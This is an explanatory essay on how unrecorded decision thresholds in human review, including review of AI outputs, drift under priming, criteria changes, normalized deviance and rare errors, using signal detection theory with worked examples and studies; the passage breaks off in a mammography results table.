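# Unrecorded decision thresholds in human review and how they drift under operational pressure

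## How the threshold sets the accuracy of the whole system

Radiologists reading X-rays, inspectors on a production line and employees checking AI-drafted letters all have to decide how much evidence of a fault is enough to reject an item. That amount is the reviewer's threshold. A reviewer with a strict threshold rejects on little evidence, and one with a lax threshold needs much. Few organisations write the threshold down, and it can drift, which means that it changes over time without anyone deciding to change it.

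A reviewer can err by passing a faulty item or by rejecting a sound one. A reviewer who becomes stricter passes fewer faulty items but rejects more sound ones. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions on uncertain evidence that took its modern form in the early 1950s, quantifies this tradeoff. It predicts how many faulty items get through from the share of items that are faulty before review, the reviewer's ability to tell them from sound ones, and how strict the reviewer's threshold is.

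### From a threshold to an error rate

The reviewer forms an impression of how suspect each item looks. Faulty items look more suspect on average, but some sound items look odd and some faulty ones look clean. The simplest version of the theory places all these impressions on one scale. It assumes that impressions of sound items follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that impressions of faulty items follow another of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations of the curves. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess.

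Set the zero of the scale halfway between the peaks, so that the sound items centre on −d′/2 and the faulty ones on +d′/2. The reviewer rejects whatever looks more suspect than a certain point, the criterion c. The catch rate H is then the part of the faulty curve that lies beyond c, and the false rejection rate F is the part of the sound curve that lies beyond c:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

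Here Φ(x) stands for the share of a normal curve below x. The function z reverses Φ and turns a share back into a distance, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both lines gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Their difference is the sensitivity, and half their sum, with the sign changed, is the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the threshold sits midway between the peaks, and it is laxer when c is positive and stricter when c is negative. Wixted (2026) gives the same two formulas in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* and warns that neither works when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. When someone catches all N faults, Wixted replaces the rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, which is 0.98 for 25 faults.

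The error rate after review needs one more quantity, the error rate before review, e. Of all items, a share e is faulty, and the reviewer passes 1 − H of those. A share 1 − e is sound, and the reviewer passes 1 − F of those. Among the released items, the proportion of errors is therefore

e(1 − H) / [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)(1 − F)]

A reviewer who catches every faulty item reduces the error rate among released items to zero. If a reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones, H = F at every threshold, so the factors cancel and the released items contain errors at the rate e, the same as before review. A stricter threshold would make this reviewer reject more work without lowering the error rate.

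### Ten thousand items at four thresholds

The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer with d′ = 2 performs on 10,000 items, 5% of them faulty, as the threshold moves from the midpoint towards the lax end. The items and the reviewer's ability to judge them stay the same. Escaped errors are faulty items that pass review.

| Criterion c | Faults caught (of 500) | Escaped errors | False rejections (of 9,500) | Error rate after review | Correct decisions |
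|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 421 | 79 | 1,507 | 0.98% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 346 | 154 | 635 | 1.7% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 250 | 250 | 216 | 2.6% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 154 | 346 | 59 | 3.5% | 96% |

Escaped errors more than quadruple from the top row to the bottom, and the error rate after review climbs most of the way back to the original 5%. Yet the share of correct decisions rises from 84% to 96%. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so the lax reviewer avoids 1,448 false rejections but misses 266 more faults. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a manager who ranks reviewers by accuracy will reward the drift. Accuracy peaks at a criterion of about 1.47, where the reviewer catches 159 of the 500 faults. Releasing the whole queue unread would score 95%, well above the reviewer at c = 0.

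The threshold can also outweigh skill. A reviewer who is much better at telling faults from non-faults (d′ = 3), but whose criterion is still 1.5, misses half the faults, or 250. That is more than three times as many as the less able reviewer misses at c = 0.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses the accuracy of decisions when a person may accept or override an AI system's recommendations. If the system is right in a share a of cases and the person accepts a share A of its recommendations at random, expected accuracy is (1 − a) + (2a − 1)A. With a = 0.95, as in the table, accuracy rises steadily with A. Someone who passes half the items at random decides correctly 50% of the time, someone who passes 90% does so 86% of the time, and someone who passes everything does so 95% of the time. In each case, 5% of the released items are faulty. The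 paper also shows that anyone who accepts less than a share 2a − 1 of the recommendations, here 90%, must be less accurate than the system alone. The reviewer at c = 0 rejects 19% of the items, and so could not match the accuracy of passing everything unread even if the rejections included all 500 faults.

In real data too, people with equal accuracy can have different thresholds. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, under five interface designs. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the designs, but in the three that displayed an AI recommendation, participants needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working without AI did (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower).

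Accuracy can also fall when the threshold becomes stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, half of which were faulty, and attached accounts of varying length of how the recommender had supposedly checked its work. When the evidence was not labelled with the option it concerned, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 without an account to 0.70 with a detailed one. Almost all of the fall came from false rejections, which rose from 39% to 60% of the sound items, while the models still caught at least 99% of the faulty ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity held and only the criterion moved. The counts clearly show the rise in false rejections, but the claim about sensitivity is less certain because, with a catch rate so close to 1, the computed d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates.

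### The price that a threshold implies

Whether c = 0 or c = 1.5 is better depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let an escaped error cost C_E and a false rejection C_F, each compared with the right decision on the same item. The expected cost per item is

e × C_E × (1 − H) + (1 − e) × C_F × F

Now loosen the threshold slightly. Some extra faults get through, in proportion to the height of the faulty curve at c, and some false rejections disappear, in proportion to the height of the sound curve at c. As long as the saving exceeds the loss, loosening pays. The cheapest threshold lies where the two balance, which happens when the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound curve equals

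β = [(1 − e)/e] × [C_F/C_E]

For two normal curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of that ratio of heights is −½(c − d′/2)² + ½(c + d′/2)². The squares cancel and leave d′ × c. Setting d′ × c equal to ln(β) gives the optimum:

c* = ln(β)/d′

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) state the result with four separate payoffs. They define the loss from a false rejection as the value of passing a sound item minus the value of rejecting it, so a forgone benefit counts as a loss. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) find the optimum by calculating the expected value of every possible position of the criterion and choosing the position with the highest value. With either method, the optimum itself moves towards the lax end as errors become rarer,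 because (1 − e)/e grows.

The formula also runs backwards. Anyone who knows e, d′ and the criterion that a reviewer in fact uses can solve for the costs that would make this criterion the best one:

C_E/C_F = [(1 − e)/e] × exp(−d′ × c)

In the example this is 19 × exp(−2c). At c = 0, an escaped error counts as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. The ratio falls to about 7 at c = 0.5 and about 2.6 at c = 1. At c = 1.5 it is 0.95, which would be right only for an organisation that considered rejecting a good item slightly worse than releasing a bad one. Few organisations that employ reviewers hold that view, but a team can reach this threshold without anyone proposing it.

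The counts in the table give much the same ratios of false rejections to additional faults caught. Tightening the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 catches 96 more faults and adds 157 false rejections, or 1.6 per fault. The ratio rises to 4.4 between 1.0 and 0.5, and to nearly 12 between 0.5 and 0, because each tightening moves the threshold further into the range where sound items are concentrated.

This kind of counting works even when the curves are not normal. Chen and colleagues applied it to their auditing models. Per 1,000 items, half of them faulty, moving from no account to a detailed one cut missed errors from 7 to 0 and raised false rejections from 195 to 300. If both mistakes count equally, the total rises from 202 to 300. The stricter threshold adds 105 false rejections and prevents 7 missed errors, so the two thresholds are equally good when a missed error is 15 times as bad as a false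 rejection.

The harm ratio implied by a reviewer's threshold, meaning the harm of an escaped error relative to a false alarm, describes the consequences of the reviewer's decisions and is not evidence of what the reviewer believes. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily shift their criterion when experiments vary the payoffs, so a reviewer at c = 1 may consider escaped errors very harmful but fail to act accordingly. Two reviewers' implied ratios also cannot be compared from c alone, because the ratio depends on d′ as well. At c = 1 and 5% faults, the implied ratio is 7 for a reviewer with d′ = 1 and 0.95 for one with d′ = 3.

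Using a single ratio also assumes that all escaped errors do about the same harm. Suppose a queue mixes two classes of document, each 5% faulty, and an escaped error does as much harm as 10 false rejections in one class and 28 in the other. The average is 19, so a reviewer who cannot tell the classes apart should stay at c = 0. A reviewer who can should use 0.32 for the class with less harmful errors and −0.19 for the other, which do not average to zero. In an example about commuting by bicycle when rain may be light or heavy, Lynn and colleagues also found that equal changes in harm above and below the mean moved the best criterion by unequal amounts.

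### The same model in the oversight of AI

Laws and guidelines increasingly require a person to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, and that person's main task is to notice when an output is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study this task. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can detect errors. The threshold corresponds to what they call response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for one. Features of the task, the AI system and the person may affect either. The paper argues for using the theory but does not measure how overseers behave.

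Low sensitivity and a lax threshold need different remedies. An overseer with low sensitivity needs better information, more training or an easier comparison. An overseer with a lax threshold may see a problem and still let it go, in which case more training in spotting problems would do little to reduce the number of errors that escape.

Langer and colleagues use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Identifying unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness, a step that the 10,000-item example leaves out. A set of hiring recommendations may meet a standard of equal selection rates between groups but violate one of equal treatment for equally qualified applicants. Changing the standard changes e and moves items between the sound and faulty curves. If an overseer privately applies a different standard from the organisation's, many of the items they reject will be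 ones the organisation counts as sound. The overseer will therefore seem to have poor sensitivity, and moving the threshold cannot fix that.

When an AI system flags suspect items, the reviewer needs two thresholds, one for flagged items and one for the rest. Douer and Meyer show that someone who understands the system's reliability should update the odds of a fault according to the flag, then apply the cost formula to each group separately. Suppose that a classifier with the same sensitivity as the reviewer, d′ = 2, and a criterion of 0 screens the 10,000 items first. About 22% of the items it flags are faulty, against about 1% of the rest. A reviewer who considers an escaped error 19 times as costly as a false rejection should then use c = −0.83 for the flagged items and c = +0.83 for the others. Both thresholds follow from the same cost ratio, but a record of only their average would not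 describe the reviewer's behaviour on either group. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the classifier do not make their mistakes on the same items.

### Where the model is too simple

*Beyond detection rate*, an article on lapses of sustained attention, explains that the basic theory puts all the evidence about an item on one scale. But some kinds of fault are easier to detect than others. Suppose half of the 500 faults are obvious, with a peak 3 units above that of the sound items, and half are subtle, with a peak only 1 unit above. A reviewer who rejects everything more than 2 units above the sound peak catches 210 of the 250 obvious faults and 40 of the 250 subtle ones. The total is 250 of 500, with 216 false rejections, so the formulas give d′ = 2 and c = 1, as in the third row of the table. A supervisor who saw only d′ and c would not learn that the reviewer misses 84% of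 the subtle faults.

Equal width is also a convenience. Wixted points out that measured data often depart from it, and mentions versions of the theory that let the widths differ. Faulty items may well vary more than sound ones, since an item can be faulty in many ways. If the faulty curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and its peak is 2 units above that of the sound items, a reviewer with a threshold 1 unit above the sound peak will have a computed d′ of 1.67. If the same reviewer moves to 2.5 units, the computed d′ rises to 2.17. Anyone comparing the two periods would conclude that the reviewer had improved, although only the threshold had moved. A more robust measure is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold varies. It doesn't require the distributions to have a particular shape, but it measures only sensitivity,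 not where on the curve the reviewer works.

The formulas treat the threshold as fixed during the period of measurement. De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, call this a central assumption of the theory and say that mounting evidence contradicts it, since observers keep adjusting their threshold to the demands of the task. Random variation in the threshold adds to the spread of the evidence, and the formulas cannot separate the two. If a reviewer with d′ = 2 has a threshold that varies randomly from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.5, the computed sensitivity is 2/√1.25, or about 1.79, so the reviewer appears less able to tell cases apart than they are.

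Many organisations add a second reviewer to catch more errors, but the model is easy to misuse here. At c = 1, a single reviewer lets through half the faults. Two such reviewers, if either may reject, let through a quarter, 125 of the 500, while false rejections rise from 216 to 427. Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the two reviewers miss faulty items independently. Douer and Meyer attach the same condition to their upper bound for a person and a machine working together, √(d′₁² + d′₂²), which is 2.83 for two detectors with d′ = 2. If the two reviewers' impressions of the faulty items correlate at 0.5, 167 faults get past both. If their impressions are identical, 250 do, and the second reviewer catches no additional faults. Reviewers who learned from the same guideline and read the same machine-written explanation probably share many of their impressions, and faint faults are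 hard for both to see.

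## How a tolerance forms without anyone deciding on it

Reviewers seldom start with a criterion. They receive a guideline, a queue and perhaps some examples, and gradually develop a sense of what passes. The guideline's wording, the first items in the queue, the most common faults and earlier decisions on similar cases all shape that sense. It can form without anyone asking how many missed errors the organisation is willing to accept.

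### What the guideline leaves open

A guideline can list the faults to look for without settling how much evidence of a fault should lead to rejection. Even a rule that looks precise can leave open what counts as a fault. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to evaluate the output of a language model. The model had been instructed to pick up to three well-known entities out of a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. All nine participants adopted a matching requirement. One thought it meant that if a tweet contained #Nike, Nike should not appear in the output at all. Another wanted Nike in the output, but without the hashtag sign. Both received the same automatic check for the "#" character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

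Vaguer criteria leave more for reviewers to decide. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria for judging model answers from ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models. For a question about weight loss, one model proposed that the answer should advise against potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans. A dietitian wrote that it should not include specific diets such as ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. A reviewer using the model's criterion has to decide whether a ketogenic diet is harmful, and two reviewers could decide differently for months before either noticed. Another dietitian set numerical limits for breakfast cereals of less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Even then, a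 reviewer would have to decide what to do with an answer that recommends three suitable cereals and a fourth with 21% for added sugar.

That last difficulty is deciding how separate failings add up. One of the nine practitioners whom Shankar and colleagues observed distinguished requirements that an output may fail from those it "must absolutely pass". In the software they used, participants gave each whole output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and three of the nine found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while voting. Each vote therefore included a weighting of the criteria that the participant had not written down.

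Reviewers can also notice the same shortcoming and judge its seriousness differently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored chatbot answers on a five-point scale. One prompt asked for help planning a journey to a meeting. The first evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it contained no actual train schedule. The second also noted the lack of a timetable and travel costs, but gave a middling score. The third gave the highest score without comment, so it is unclear whether that evaluator overlooked the omission or did not mind it.

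People who judge whether documents are relevant to a search query often disagree in this way. Of 40 people who judged documents from a standard test collection, only about 12 used roughly the same threshold for relevance as the collection's official judges.

Reviewers can agree on most items despite such a gap. Take the hypothetical reviewer with d′ = 2 and the queue of 10,000 items, 5% of them faulty, and add a colleague who forms exactly the same impression of every item. If one has a criterion of 0.5 and the other of 1.0, they disagree on 515 items, 96 of them faulty and 419 sound. They agree on 95% of the queue, but the reviewer at 1.0 lets through 250 faults and the reviewer at 0.5 lets through 154. If both reviewed the same random sample of 100 items, their manager would expect about five disagreements, only one of them over a faulty item. With real reviewers, differences in skill would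 add further disagreements and make the gap in thresholds even harder to identify.

### The first items set the standard for later ones

Reviewers begin to fill gaps in the guideline based on the first items in their queue. Scholer and colleagues (2013) tested this with relevance judgments and named the effect threshold priming. Their 82 participants, recruited at the University of North Carolina, judged documents for three search topics that the researchers had chosen to be unfamiliar. The documents appeared one at a time, and participants could not revise their scores. The first batch, about 40% of what each person judged, held highly relevant, moderately relevant or non-relevant documents, depending on the group. Everyone then judged the same mixed batch.

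Participants who started with non-relevant documents gave the common batch higher average scores than the other groups did, and their scores differed most from those of the expert judges. If calling a document irrelevant corresponds to rejecting it, starting with poor documents had made these participants lax, because a mediocre document looks good after a run of useless ones.

The participants' decisions do not show whether their threshold moved or the documents looked different to them. Suppose a run of bad items makes every later item seem half a standard deviation less suspect. The reviewer will then reject exactly the same items as someone whose impressions have not changed but whose threshold is half a standard deviation higher. Both reviewers will miss the same errors, although the first would sincerely deny having relaxed.

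It is unclear how long the effect lasts in ordinary work. Scholer and colleagues reported that participants recalibrated once they began to see documents of varying relevance, and they recommended showing assessors several levels of relevance early. Real queues rarely open with a block as long and uniform as the experiment's, but a reviewer who joins in the week after a bad software release, or who trains on a folder of notorious failures, sees something fairly close to it.

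Standards also drift without any such arrangement. When relevance assessors receive documents in an order unrelated to relevance, the documents they accept still tend to cluster in time. They also judge very similar documents more consistently when less time passes between them.

Language models that judged documents in batches showed a similar effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on batches that opened with either all perfectly relevant or all irrelevant documents, followed by documents that human judges had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Each of the ten topics had 20 trials. With four opening documents and four later ones, all the models scored the later documents lower after a relevant opening than after an irrelevant one on most topics. With eight of each, three models still did this, but the larger Llama 2 model did the reverse.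 Newer models have since replaced all four, so the result matters mainly as a warning that the order of the queue may still affect judgments when a model replaces a human reviewer.

### Criteria that change during the grading

Priming alters how strictly a reviewer applies a standard. The standard itself can also change during grading, including what counts as a fault. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Their "criteria" are the requirements an output has to meet, such as a maximum length, and are unrelated to the measured criterion c.

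The study's nine participants all had experience building products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks for 100 outputs while thinking aloud, using EvalGen, a tool that proposed criteria and collected grades. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but found out what their criteria were by grading. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. Some went back and changed earlier grades. The two participants who graded a few outputs before writing any criteria still refined their criteria afterwards.

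In the clearest case of reinterpretation, two participants began by rejecting any output with an extracted entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied in this respect, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. If each output lists three entities, and each entity has an independent 10% chance of not being a proper noun, the original rule rejects 27% of outputs and the revised rule rejects just under 3%. A supervisor who looked only at the rejection rate would think the model had improved greatly, even though it was the same model.

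Criteria drift can make reviewers stricter, as when they add a criterion, or more lenient, as when they change "all" to "most". Shankar and colleagues did not count how often each happened or measure the effect on the pass rate, so their study shows that standards move but not which way they tend to move. They acknowledge that the sample was small and consisted of experienced developers, and that nobody had time for many rounds of revision. The study also ended before deployment, so it could not track how standards change over months of routine use.

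Szymanski and colleagues designed their study to observe the change as it happened. Their twenty human participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes revising them while looking at three model answers. The criteria changed between the two phases here too. They also converged, because experts, lay users and language models all added criteria about features present in the answers. Experts responded to errors and lay users to gaps. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by models after seeing the answers could reinforce errors or fit flawed responses too closely. The study cannot show how often people would revise without being asked, because the instructions asked participants to refine their criteria or add to them.

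When reviewers converge in this way, it is risky to treat their agreement as a sign that their standard is sound. Reviewers who all look at the same three answers will tend to want more of what is good in them and less of what is visibly bad. If all three answers fail to meet a requirement in the same inconspicuous way, that requirement may not occur to any of the reviewers.

### Three evaluators over three rounds

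Oliveira and colleagues followed a group for longer. Of the six members of the research team, one managed the material, three evaluated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, and two analysed the evaluations. The first round had ten prompts about real events, the second had seven about everyday problems, and the third had six designed to mislead, some about things that did not exist.

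The evaluators did not settle on a shared standard. By the third round, they only had to say whether an answer contained problems and describe them, but they still differed, which Oliveira and colleagues attribute to individual calibration, tolerance for ambiguity and "personal thresholds for what counts as good enough". Even when their scores matched, their reasons could differ. All three evaluators gave the same verdict on a chatbot's answer about a law restricting AI in state schools, but one thought the answer out of date, another incomplete and the third off topic. These three standards could have produced three different scores on another answer.

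The paper also concludes that evaluators drifted towards accepting speculation as good enough. In the third round, for example, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes that might have belonged to it. No evaluator reported this. The evidence that their tolerance had grown is weak, though, because both the tasks and the forms changed between rounds. The first form asked for scores on detailed criteria, the second also asked about satisfaction and clarity, and the third replaced the five-point scale with yes or no. An evaluator whose threshold never changed could still have answered each form differently. The study documents that differences persisted among three colleagues who knew the purpose of the exercise, but it did not measure whether those differences grew.

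### When a changed standard is an improvement

Some of what looks like drift is learning. A reviewer who has read fifty outputs knows more about how they can fail than someone who wrote the guideline before any existed. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants with teachers, who often update a marking scheme as they discover students' common errors. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw, and any change to the prompt or the model brings new outputs. They also draw a parallel with the courts, where standards are never completely fixed because new cases keep coming in. The parallel is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it.

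Experts, too, can find that their first standard was wrong. In one comparison of two groups of relevance assessors, the more expert group reconsidered documents that it had rejected and the other group had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant after all. Anyone who had treated the experts' first judgments as final would have recorded the other group's correct decisions as errors.

Some reasons for changing a standard are better than others. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" might have realised that an occasional common noun would do no harm to whoever used the output, or they might have become used to a fault that the model kept producing. The study does not show which, and the participants may not have known themselves.

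The cost formula does not support the second reason, because the best threshold gets stricter as faults become more common. If an escaped error is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the best criterion for the reviewer with d′ = 2 falls from 0 when 5% of items are faulty to about −0.78 when 20% are. A reviewer who relaxes because a fault has become common is therefore adjusting the threshold in the wrong direction, unless the fault is less harmful than assumed or rejecting an item has become more expensive. The same is true of a reviewer who becomes lax after a run of poor items, as in the priming experiment.

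Teachers who change a marking scheme halfway through can regrade the scripts they have already marked. The new standard then applies to everyone, and the teacher sees which earlier marks it changes. Reviewers in a production queue usually cannot do the same, because the earlier items have already gone out. Dated versions of the criteria and a file of borderline examples can partly make up for this, but most of the changes described so far were never written down.

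### How an accepted exception becomes the precedent

A reviewer who passes a doubtful item creates an example of what is acceptable. Reviewers may then compare the next doubtful item with that example instead of with the original limit. If each comparison allows a little more than the last, they can end up passing items that nobody would have accepted at the start. Precedent can also keep reviewers strict. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

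The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the slide towards leniency in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. She studied the series of decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew members on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The designers had not intended hot gas to reach either ring.

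After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the primary rings. This was a design failure by the original standard. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, investigated the damage and eventually estimated how deep the erosion was likely to go. Tests on damaged rings indicated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal. The working standard changed from no erosion to erosion within a safety margin.

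Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated over the following years. A sign of danger appeared, the people responsible formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became part of the evidence at the next review. In December 1982, NASA stopped classifying the joint as one with a dependable backup, and later approved a waiver so that flights could continue. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at about 53°F (12°C), engineers found soot between two rings, which meant that gas had passed the first. On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring in another joint and damaged the secondary one. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem, and then waived it for each flight that followed.

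On the evening before the last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan's central claim is that the people involved did not think they were breaking rules. They followed the procedures for handling anomalies, and those procedures had turned a defect into an accepted condition. An engineer who objected in 1986 had to argue against many signed decisions that erosion was tolerable.

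Two mistakes about evidence made that file more reassuring than it should have been. The first was to treat the safe return of earlier flights as proof of safety. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. If each flight carries the same risk, 24 flights without a disaster are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 12% per flight. The second mistake was to claim a safety margin for damage that the design did not allow. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to this idea, writing that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

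The engineers and managers also made the mistake of looking only at flights with damaged rings when they discussed the effect of cold. Those flights alone showed no clear relation between damage and temperature. The commission included the flights without damage and found that three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, as did all four colder flights. A review team that studies only its known errors can miss a pattern in the same way.

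The main criticism of Vaughan's account, made by Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex systems, is that it attributes to culture what was really an exercise of power. Engineers at Thiokol had not come to regard the erosion as normal. In the summer of 1985 they had warned in writing of a catastrophe, and on the final evening they asked for a delay, but managers with a schedule and a customer to consider overruled them. Vaughan did consider schedule pressure, but she treated it as something that had become part of how everyone at NASA and its contractors judged risk.

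The two accounts fit different parts of the story. Gradual acceptance explains well how a fault that should have grounded the shuttle in 1981 had become a routine agenda item by 1985, but it explains the last evening less well, because by then people were objecting openly. When a whole team has come to accept a fault, its members will honestly tell a manager that nothing is wrong, and only a comparison with the original standard will reveal the change. If some members object and are overruled, someone already knows about the problem, and the organisation has to make sure that the objection reaches a person who can act on it.

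Challenger is also a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many deviations that turn out to be harmless, and no commission investigates those. The case shows how a standard can loosen gradually, but we cannot estimate from it how often accepting an exception leads to that.

### Just beyond the limit, and well inside it

In factories, the limit is often a number on a drawing, yet inspectors still pass parts that are slightly outside it. Quality engineers call this flinching. An inspector finds that a part is slightly over the permitted size and records a value just within it. Sizes of machined parts normally become steadily less common further from the average, so a histogram with a pile of readings just inside the limit and a gap just outside it suggests that inspectors, not the machine, produced the pattern.

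A small allowance can have a large effect because most parts that fall outside a limit are only slightly outside it. Suppose the diameters of a batch of shafts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, and the upper limit is two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of the shafts are too large. An inspector who allows another half a standard deviation, or 0.01 mm, will reject only 0.6% of the shafts and pass nearly three quarters of the oversized ones.

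Inspectors can have defensible reasons for accepting a part that measures slightly over the limit. Measuring instruments are imprecise, so the part may actually be slightly under it. But readings slightly under the limit are just as uncertain, and an inspector who flinches considers the uncertainty only when it favors accepting the part.

Reviewers can also become more tolerant because they fear the consequences of a rejection. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming described a factory where the daily percentage of defective items stayed below 10% and varied less than it would have by chance alone. He traced this to an inspector who was frightened by a rumour that the manager would close the factory if the figure ever reached 10%. The inspector was protecting the jobs of 300 people. The official definition of a defect had not changed, and nobody had told the inspector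 to relax it.

Reviewers can also be stricter than the written pass mark. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding ability, counts a proposed change to a program as successful if the program then passes a set of automatic tests. Maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, also consider things the tests do not cover, such as whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed these tests. It reported in 2026 that they would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The result shows how much of the maintainers' standard the tests leave out, but not that the AI systems were incapable of meeting it, because they could not revise their changes in response to comments,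 as a human contributor normally would. A company that releases whatever passes its tests has adopted the laxer standard, whether or not anyone there has compared the two.

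## What happens to the threshold when errors are rare

As an AI system improves, its reviewers see fewer faults and tend to miss a larger share of those that remain. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the proportion of items that contain what a person is looking for. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers changed only the prevalence. Halving a model's errors may therefore not halve the errors that get past review.

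### Slower to reject and quicker to stop looking

Most of the evidence comes from visual search. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays. Tools appeared in 2% of one set of 2,000 images and in half of another set of a few hundred. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Later work found the reverse when almost every image contained a target. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, lowering the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

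The drop in false alarms suggests that the threshold moved. Volunteers who had only become worse at recognising tools would have made more false alarms as well as more misses. *You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on detecting fake identity cards, also suggests that people need less evidence to accept that two faces belong to the same person when mismatches are rare.

According to the leading account of the effect, rarity changes both the threshold for evidence and the stopping point, which is how long a person looks before passing an item after finding nothing. A reviewer who stops too early never reaches the false claim, unlike one who reads it and lets it go.

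Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people searching for rare targets are also quicker to report that there is none. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tracked participants' eyes and secretly inserted a target partway through a search to control how soon people could find it. When participants found targets early, they inspected fewer objects on displays without a target and gave up sooner, in one condition by more than 3 seconds, or 25%. If document reviewers behave the same way, those who usually find faults in the opening paragraphs will learn to stop before the end.

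The usual formulas cannot distinguish early stopping from a change in the evidence threshold. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 starts to pass 20% of items before reaching anything suspect, but judges the rest as before. The catch rate would fall from 84% to 67% and the false rejection rate from 16% to 13%. The computed criterion would rise to 0.35 and the computed d′ would fall to 1.59, although the reviewer's ability to detect faults and standard of evidence had not changed.

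Habit may also contribute. Someone who has pressed "pass" fifty times in a row may press it again before registering a fault. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that such slips have not succeeded as a general explanation of the effect.

### Fifty cancers in a hospital's queue

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists doing their ordinary work. They selected 100 mammograms, 50 with cancers confirmed by biopsy and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancers were visible only in hindsight, on images that a radiologist had originally passed.

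Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to a hospital's screening queue under fictitious names. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. The added cases raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case had been added. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours.

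| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
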